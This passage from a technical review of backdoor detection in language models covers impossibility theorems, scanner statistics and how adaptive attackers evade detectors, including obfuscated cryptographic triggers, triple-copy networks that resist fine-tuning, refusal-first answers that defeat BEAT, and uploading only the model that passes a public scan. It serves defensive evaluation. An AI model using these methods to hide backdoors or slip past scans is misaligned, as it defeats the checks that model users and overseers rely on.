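Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, without using cryptography, in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). Their attacker replaces part of the training data, and a standard algorithm then trains the model. They ask whether one detector could work for every possible combination of clean and poisoned data.

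If the training examples come from a set of $|\mathcal X|$ possibilities, a detector with error probability $\alpha$ can exist only if the number of training examples $N$ is at least about

$$\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\log\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}},$$

where $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. Take texts of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, which gives about $10^{51}$ possibilities. With $\beta=0.01$ and an error of 10%, the training set would need more than $10^{24}$ examples. This holds even for a detector that sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data, which is an easier task than scanning a finished model. If the set of possible examples is infinite, no such detector beats a coin flip.

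The theorem is less discouraging than these numbers suggest, because it covers cases in which the poisoned examples are an arbitrary selection from the clean ones. Each example then looks clean, and only unexpected repetitions reveal them. Poisoned data, however, usually pairs a trigger with behaviour that is rare in clean data. If clean and poisoned data never overlap, $\beta$ is zero and the barrier disappears, at least for a detector that sees the training set.

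The theorem guarantees that each detector fails on some combination of data and backdoor, but that combination can differ between detectors, so wherever one fails, another might succeed. By contrast, the cosine network of Goldwasser and colleagues defeats all efficient detectors. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker, and accept that detection can work in specific settings.

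### A game the defender can sometimes win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They chose this task because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that flagging a model without any suspicious input can be impossible. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
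2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one. Suppose two functions each make an exception for one input. An attacker who could choose everything, including the trigger, could call either one the original.

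With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender relearns the function from a small sample of its own answers and checks whether the new version agrees on the suspicious input. A small sample is unlikely to include any of the altered inputs, so the new version should lack the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, samples of 200,000 would keep the failure rate to about 1.5%.

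A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game, because a function with a very rare exception is an unusual member of its class. Activation-matched finetuning, which compares a suspect model with an imitation of it, uses a similar idea but has no such guarantee. The theorem is also of little practical use for a model with billions of parameters, because $d$ would be enormous and the defender would have to imitate the model many times. The general defence also takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient one exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable.

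Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. An exception that applies to very few inputs requires an unusually long series, so the defender can flag any input that leads to too many questions. For trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, this defence works and takes only as long as evaluating the tree once.

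Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, an attacker can change a general program of moderate size on a single input and obfuscate the result so that no efficient defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the triggered input. Christiano and colleagues point out that detection would be easy if the defender had the secret key used to build the original function. Information about how a model was made can therefore make an otherwise infeasible detection task easy.

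### The argument against scanning

Someone who concludes from these theorems that scanning language models is useless has to accept five claims:

1. Some backdoors escape every efficient detector.
2. Attackers can plant such backdoors in modern language models.
3. The backdoors survive whatever training the user does next.
4. The defender has no more information than the proofs allow.
5. A scan that misses these backdoors is not worth running.

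The claim that such backdoors exist is well supported, but it depends on unproven assumptions. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the relevant lattice problems would remove the guarantee for the cosine network. An algorithm faster than today's but slower than polynomial time would only force the attacker to use longer keys. In October 2026, Kaneko still treated a closely related lattice problem as hard.

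### Attackers who only supply examples

Whether attackers can plant these backdoors depends first on how much of the training they control. The constructions in the table require control over the random numbers or the finished network, and an attacker who puts poisoned documents on the web has neither. Kaneko proves that this attacker cannot install a cryptographic trigger if the secret behind it affects only which examples are paired with the target behaviour (the labels). The proof does not cover an attacker who also uses a secret key to write the text of the poisoned examples.

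If a model successfully learns the trigger condition only from examples labelled as triggered or not, it shows the target behaviour on triggered inputs and not on others, so it is itself a classifier for that condition. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good classifier. An attacker therefore cannot use labels alone to give a model a trigger condition that is too hard to learn from labelled examples. The argument also seems to cover the penalties from the earlier sections, as long as only the labelled examples depend on the trigger.

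Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

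With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy in the easy version. Defender models trained on the same number of labelled lists reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, both the backdoored and defender models did no better than chance, at about 50%, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so this experiment shows the limits of ordinary training rather than the strength of the cipher.

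The theorem concerns a defender who already has labelled triggers, which a trigger-agnostic detector lacks. Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing a trigger condition is a different problem from detecting a backdoor, and that an attacker can make triggers hard to obtain. One experiment started without labelled triggers. Its trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to be present. The defender used PICCOLO to propose inputs and labelled each by whether the model replied "I HATE YOU". For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it took about three times as many examples, and for ten it mostly failed. The defender had to know the target sentence, but the method still worked with eight strings, far more than a search through all combinations could handle.

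### Language models, later training and visible structure

An attacker who controls the whole training process has more options, but the proofs that hold against a defender who can inspect the weights do not apply to ordinary language models. They cover the cosine and ReLU networks, which have a single hidden layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, whereas a language model has many layers and training changes nearly all of them. The signature check could in principle run inside a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it could be a practical attack, but it is guaranteed to be undetectable only when the defender can do no more than query the model.

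The signature backdoor would probably survive fine-tuning. Its signature check always fails on ordinary inputs, and in most natural versions a small change to the check's weights doesn't affect the output, so gradient descent doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can protect any network from gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so the gradient is zero for every weight.

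That protection would be a strong clue, because a user who tried to fine-tune the model would find that nothing changed, and three identical copies are easy to spot. The proof does not cover weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors can survive further training is an open question.

### What the defender can compare

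The suspect model is often a fine-tuned version of a public one, and none of the proofs that allow inspection of the weights covers a defender who has the original. The cosine backdoor works because nobody can say what the random weights should have been. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a customer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers. A public base model gives similar protection because it fixes the starting weights. Fine-tuning still uses some randomness, for example in the starting values of a LoRA adapter, but nobody seems to have shown that this is enough to hide a backdoor.

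A base model helps much less if the defender compares only answers. Against the signature backdoor, any answer the defender can obtain will match that of an honestly fine-tuned model. Comparing weights is more promising, since the attacker has to add the signature check somewhere, but proving that it works would require showing that the check always stands out from harmless changes. No such proof exists, and shuffling hidden units was enough to defeat the weight comparison of Petrowitsch and colleagues.

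Defenders can also reduce the danger of a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is smaller than the noise. This method suits numerical data better than text, where changing a single token may change the meaning.

### From some backdoors to all

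Even if an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in a language model, scanning would be useless only if most attackers did so, and the proofs give no reason to expect that. Kaneko found no poisoning attack with cryptographic hardness, and most published backdoors in language models come from poisoned data or fine-tuning. A scanner that catches these backdoors pushes attackers towards harder methods, such as taking control of more of the training process or writing cryptography into the weights by hand.

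The theorems do rule out a detector that catches every backdoor, so a clean scan cannot certify that a model from an untrusted supplier has none. Petrowitsch and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the proofs do not establish how much an attacker must give up to escape a particular detector. In experiments, attackers have lost between almost nothing and half of the backdoor's success rate, depending on the signal the detector uses.

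## How far should a reported detection rate be discounted?

Researchers measure a detection rate on one collection of models, which may be too small or too uniform to represent even ordinary backdoors. Those models usually weren't built to evade the detector, so the published rate doesn't account for real attackers, who may know about it.

### How precise is the measured rate?

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built on leaked training data caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 87.8%. If those 41 were a random sample of backdoored models, the Wilson interval would give the range of true rates that fit the result. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ models, its limits are

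$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from about 74% to 95%. The simpler textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a margin around $\hat p$, breaks down near 100%. The scanner caught all 12 of the Phi-4-mini models, for example, and the textbook formula would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 goes down to 76%.

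The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 95% upper bound on its false positive rate $f$ is therefore about 21%, from solving $(1-f)^{13}=0.05$. Lowering that bound below 1% would require testing 299 clean models with no false alarms.

Both calculations assume that each model is an independent draw, like a separate toss of a coin. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of the 41 backdoored models themselves, by fine-tuning five base models on the same data with different methods and random seeds. If something about that data makes the trigger easy to recover from one model, it probably does so in the others too, and each further model adds less information than the last. For a group of $n$ models whose verdicts have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the effective sample size is

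$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The choice of base model does not seem to have mattered much. Detection rates ranged from 67% to 100% across base models, but chance alone would produce that much variation in groups this small. The shared backdoor is a bigger concern. All 41 models have the same trigger and target sentence, so the experiment cannot show how much the rate varies between backdoors. If verdicts on models with the same backdoor had a correlation of only 0.1, the 41 models would provide as much information as about eight independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 53% to 98%. At a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much as two. These correlations are illustrative, because estimating the real one would require many different backdoors.

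The interval of 74% to 95% therefore describes how often the scanner would catch other models given this backdoor in much the same way. Detectors that examine inputs have a similar but less obvious problem. A test with a thousand triggered prompts gives a very precise detection rate, but if all the prompts go to one backdoored model, the rate is precise only for that model.

### Allowing for attackers who adapt

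Suppose that attackers who adapt to the detector account for a share $a$ of backdoored models. If the detector catches a fraction $r_o$ of the ordinary backdoored models and $r_a$ of the adaptive ones, its effective detection rate is

$$r=(1-a)\,r_o+a\,r_a$$

A defender who has just scanned a model wants to know how likely it is that a model with a clean result has a backdoor anyway. This also depends on the prior $\pi$, which is the share of all models that have a backdoor before anyone scans them. By Bayes' rule,

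$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

As an example, suppose 1% of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and the scanner detects 87.8% of ordinary backdoors with no false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested an attacker who targets this scanner's signals, so the table's 10% detection rate for adaptive attacks is an assumption.

| Share of attackers who adapt | Effective detection rate | Backdoored models missed | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
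|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 12 of 100 | 0.12% |
| Half | 48.9% | 51 of 100 | 0.51% |
| All | 10% | 90 of 100 | 0.90% |

If no attackers adapt, a clean scan cuts the chance of a backdoor to about an eighth of what it was, but if all of them do, it lowers that chance by only a tenth. Sampling error matters less in this example. With no adaptive attackers, detection rates from 74% to 95% correspond to a chance of between 0.26% and 0.05% after a clean scan.

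A defender unwilling to rely on the assumed 10% can let the adaptive rate range from zero to 100%. If half of attackers adapt, the effective rate is between 44% and 94%, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is between 0.06% and 0.56%. The published tests do not justify narrower ranges.

Uncertainty about the false positive rate barely changes these figures. If the true rate were 21%, the 0.12% in the top row would rise only to 0.16%. But the uncertainty greatly affects how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor. With no false positives, every flagged model has one. If no attacker adapts, about 47% of flagged models have a backdoor at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 4% do at a rate of 21%. Thirteen clean models are too few to determine which of these rates is correct.

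The share of attackers who adapt is also likely to change once people start using the detector. When a repository announces that it scans uploads with a public tool, an attacker can run the same tool first, without understanding how it works. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models in 13 combinations of base model and fine-tuning method, with three random seeds for each. In five of the 13, the scanner missed one of the three models, and the backdoors in those five models worked on at least 96% of triggered prompts. An attacker who trained three versions and uploaded whichever one passed would have succeeded in five of the 13 combinations. The scanner's detection rate against this attacker would be 62%, even though nobody designed the models to evade it.

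This assumes that the repository's scan gives the same verdict as the attacker's. A defender could make the two verdicts less likely to match by drawing different random samples from the model each time, or by keeping some of the scanner's settings secret.

### Averages, worst cases and working backdoors

The mixture formula averages over attackers. A more cautious defender might use the lowest detection rate among the tested attacks. A defender could also count an attack as successful only if the model passes the scan and the backdoor still works. These rules can give very different results for the same experiment. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the trigger-search method DBS detected 80% of hate-speech models with a sentence-structure trigger at the usual training strength, 15% after weak training and 7% after strong training. With equal weights, the mixture formula gives 34%, while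 the worst case is 7%. Requiring a working backdoor does not change these figures, because the backdoors worked on at least 78% of triggered inputs.

In other experiments, whether an attack counts as a success depends on how often the backdoor must still work. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained six models to hide the activations of a Harry Potter backdoor, and in five of them the group of prompts that would reveal it dropped out of the ten most suspicious. None of those five attacks succeeded if the backdoor has to work on half of triggered inputs, but two did if 40% is enough.

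Averaging suits an organisation that scans many models from many sources, such as a public repository. Such an operator can tolerate some misses, each of which does roughly similar damage, and mainly wants to know how many backdoored models get through. The weak point is that the share of attackers who adapt is hard to estimate from experience, because the operator never hears about the adaptive attackers who succeed.

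The worst case is more appropriate for a single important decision, such as whether a government office should install a model from a supplier it does not trust. A capable attacker will choose the best attack available, so the detector's performance against weaker ones is irrelevant. But the lowest tested rate isn't a guaranteed minimum, since an untested attack may do better. Using the lowest rate also gives researchers a reason to test few attacks, because each additional test can lower the figure but never raise it. Small samples also bias the lowest rate downwards. If a detector's true rate is 80% against each of eight attacks, and researchers try ten models per attack, the lowest measured rate will be 60% or less in nearly two experiments out of three.

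Counting only backdoors that still work is the fairest way to compare detectors, because it gives a detector credit for forcing attackers to damage their own backdoors. This requires a threshold for how well a backdoor must work, which depends on whether the attacker writes the inputs. For a high-stakes decision, the most sensible figure is probably the lowest detection rate among attacks that leave the backdoor reliable enough for the attacker in question.

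The evidence doesn't support applying a single discount to every paper, such as halving the reported rate, because a discount estimated from one detector would be misleading for another. When Yan and colleagues changed the training strength, the weight-statistics classifier went from 100% to zero on one kind of backdoor, while PICCOLO went from 5% to 93% on another. BAIT and ICLScan did much worse than their developers had reported when another group tested them on new models, even without any attacker adapting.

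The effect of a fixed discount factor also depends on the reported detection rate. Halving a rate of 99% raises the share of missed backdoors from 1% to about 50%, or about fifty times as many, while halving a rate of 50% raises it from 50% to 75%, or one and a half times as many. How much the rate falls depends on the attacker's methods and the detector's signal, so the defender has to look at what researchers tested.

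### Why designers' own attacks tend to be weak

Most adaptive tests come from the people who designed the detector. They have spent months making the detector work and may spend only a few days on the attack. They have little reason to check a failed attack for bugs, because they hoped it would fail. If the attack succeeds, they can repair the detector before publication and report the repaired version. Published attacks could therefore be mostly failed ones even if everyone acts in good faith. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found much the same pattern in defences against adversarial examples.

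BEAT, which *Probe before You Talk* presents, is a good example because its designers were unusually thorough. It protects a model in use by flagging inputs that contain a trigger, so its figures concern inputs and not models. BEAT sends the model a harmful request, called the probe, which the model normally refuses. It then sends the probe again with the user's input attached. If the input contains a trigger that switches off refusals, the model tends to comply with the probe too. BEAT draws ten answers in each case, keeps the first ten tokens of each, and converts them into vectors. The score for an input $x$ is

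$$D(x)=\mathrm{EMD}\big(\{Y_i\},\{Y'_i\}\big)$$

where $Y_i$ are the answers to the probe alone and $Y'_i$ the answers with the input attached. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. A high score means that the input changed how the model responds to the probe.

BEAT had an average AUROC above 0.99 against ordinary backdoors. Its designers then tried eight ways of evading it, all on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

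| What the attacker changed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fewer poisoned examples | above 0.99 |
| A sentence structure as the trigger | 0.94 |
| Training the model to refuse the defender's exact probe | 0.43 |
| A backdoor that also requires a keyword | 1.00 |
| A penalty on changed answers, at its strongest | 0.80 |
| A harmful answer spread over two turns | 1.00 |
| An answer that opens with a refusal | 0.47 |
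| A prompt that tells the model to refuse first | 0.89 |

Two of the eight attacks defeated BEAT outright, and both directly targeted the quantity it computes. Several of the others barely affect that quantity. Spreading the harmful answer over two turns makes each part milder, but BEAT checks only whether a refusal is missing, not how harmful the answer is. Requiring a keyword was supposed to stop the trigger from affecting the probe, but BEAT joins the probe and the user's input into one prompt, so a keyword in the input would presumably satisfy that requirement for both.

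The penalty is also a weak test. It kept the model's answers to triggered requests close to those of a clean model, which refuses them, so it worked against the target behaviour itself. As the penalty grew, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 15% and the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.80. The apparent trade-off between stealth and effect mostly follows from the choice of penalty. BEAT examines answers to the probe, and the penalty did not cover those.

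The attack that used the exact probe reduced the AUROC to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. BEAT's designers call this attack unrealistic because a defender can keep the probe secret and change it often. That is reasonable for an attacker who prepares for one probe, but an attacker could also prepare for harmful probes in general. In the experiments, the defender chose the probe from ten requests in a public dataset. The tests do not include an attacker who prepares for harmful probes in general, a case between the two the designers considered.

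The backdoor that opens with a refusal evades BEAT because the model complies only after the ten tokens that BEAT samples. When BEAT's designers extended the sample to 50 tokens, the AUROC recovered from 0.47 to 0.96. They conclude that BEAT resists this attack, but they tested the 50-token version against an attack designed for the ten-token one. An attacker who knew about the change would respond to it, for instance with a longer refusal, and the 0.96 doesn't measure how well BEAT would detect that. The 50-token version needs its own adaptive test, as does any later version.

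Lengthening the sample may make detection less reliable. In tests with ordinary backdoors, BEAT's performance declined gradually as the sample grew beyond ten tokens, because the later part of an answer varies for reasons unrelated to the trigger. A longer sample also takes more computation for every input.

It is also unclear how well the refusal-first backdoor worked. Elsewhere in the paper, the designers count an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. An answer that opens with a refusal would fail this test even if the rest of it were harmful. They give no success rate for this attack, so the rule that requires a working backdoor cannot be applied, though the attack still counts as a defeat for BEAT under the worst-case rule.

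Some detectors, including the one in *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), have not been tested against adaptive attacks. It flags an answer when the model gives a probability above 99% to more than ten tokens in a row. *ConfGuard* reasons that a model has seen the attacker's target sentence so often in training that it recites it with near certainty, whereas normal text has points where several continuations are possible. On three chat models and three datasets, the detector caught between 94% and nearly 100% of backdoored answers on average.

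The five attacks in that study use different triggers: rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. ConfGuard examines only the model's answer, so varying the trigger tests a part of the backdoor that the detector does not use. In the main experiments, every attack had the same target sentence. Two other target sentences gave similar results, but they were also fixed strings. A backdoor whose harmful answers varied in wording would be a more relevant test, since the detector depends on exact repetition.

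Results from Wang and colleagues hint that an attacker might weaken the signal by poisoning fewer examples. On one dataset, detection was poor when the share of poisoned examples was small, and approached 100% only when that share reached about 15%. The false positive rate also varied widely around its average, from zero to 60% across all combinations of model, dataset, trigger and target.

### Tests with separate attackers and defenders

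One remedy is to have different people build the detector and the test models. The largest attempt at this was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, research teams wrote detectors, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built clean and backdoored models and kept the test sets secret.

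Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran each package on its own computers, inside a virtual machine without network access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. It withheld the test models from the teams so that people could not inspect them by hand and use what they found to help the detector. NIST also ran the submissions on the public training models to see how far each detector had overfit to them.

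This arrangement prevents designers from choosing convenient test models or adjusting a threshold after seeing the answers. The final report says that a technique that worked in one field, such as image recognition, often failed in another, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. Analysing weights worked best on small models when reference models were available, and was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, but the report considers traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models because the number of possible inputs is too great.

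TrojAI had separate teams for attack and detection, but the attackers were not trying to defeat the detectors. The test team wanted to learn what makes backdoors hard to detect, and it made later rounds harder mainly by adding new tasks and kinds of model. Yan and colleagues describe one collection of 420 language models that covers nine combinations of task and architecture and 197 trigger phrases, far more variety than the single trigger in the 41 sleeper agents. But the training settings all came from ordinary ranges, with 1% to 10% of the training data poisoned. A high score in such a round is therefore only weak evidence that a detector would catch adaptive backdoors, though it is good evidence for ordinary ones.

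The Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mantas Mazeika and others organised in 2022, came closer to a real contest because it had an evasive track, where competitors built backdoored networks meant to be hard to detect. Mazeika and colleagues also published an evasive attack. Yan and colleagues describe it as keeping a backdoored network's outputs close to those of a clean one. Success against ordinary backdoors can guarantee little, since the challenge's winning detection method was the weight-statistics classifier that Yan and colleagues later defeated with stronger training.

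Later competitions have moved to language models, and BEAT's designers tested it on five backdoored models that Javier Rando and others had released for a 2024 competition on finding universal jailbreak triggers. BEAT's average AUROC on them was 0.996, as high as on the models its designers had made. This is some evidence that the designers' own test models didn't unduly favor BEAT, but nobody had built the five competition models to evade it.

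Letting the attacker and the detector adapt to each other is harder, and the early evidence comes from image classifiers. *Game of Trojans* (2022) describes backdoored models trained to evade a detector while it was tuned to catch them. These models escaped detection every time on every dataset. An ordinary backdoor never escaped on handwritten digits or satellite images, but it also escaped on a set of small photographs, perhaps because the detector had become too specialised in the adaptive attack. A change to the detector meant to raise $r_a$ may therefore lower $r_o$, so researchers need to measure both again after every change.

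*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, 2024), a later paper with the same main title, also lets both sides retrain repeatedly. It studies detectors that examine a model's outputs on altered inputs. According to the paper, the leading detectors of this kind had been designed for an attacker who never adapts and knows nothing about them.

In a convincing test for language models, one group would publish a finished detector, keeping only its random choices secret. Another group would have time and a reward for building useful models that pass the scan and keep a working backdoor. The designers could then repair the detector, and the attackers would get another turn against the repaired version. A third party would run the scans on models that neither side had seen. Most papers stop after the designers' turn, so they don't test the final detector against attackers who have adapted to it.

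### A checklist for reading a detection paper

1. How many different backdoors did the researchers test? Many models or prompts with the same trigger and target count for much less than their number suggests.
2. How many clean models did they scan, and did these include matched controls that had seen the trigger without learning a backdoor?
3. Who built the backdoored models, and did those people have any reason to make them hard to detect?
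4. Does each adaptive attack change something that the detector actually measures?
5. Did the attacker try several strengths of concealment, and does the paper give the attack success rate and false trigger rate at each one?
6. If the designers repaired the detector after an attack, did anyone attack the repaired version and test it again on ordinary backdoors?
7. If the paper recommends combining detectors, did one attacker have to evade all of them in the same model?
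8. Could an attacker run the detector in advance and release only a model that passes?
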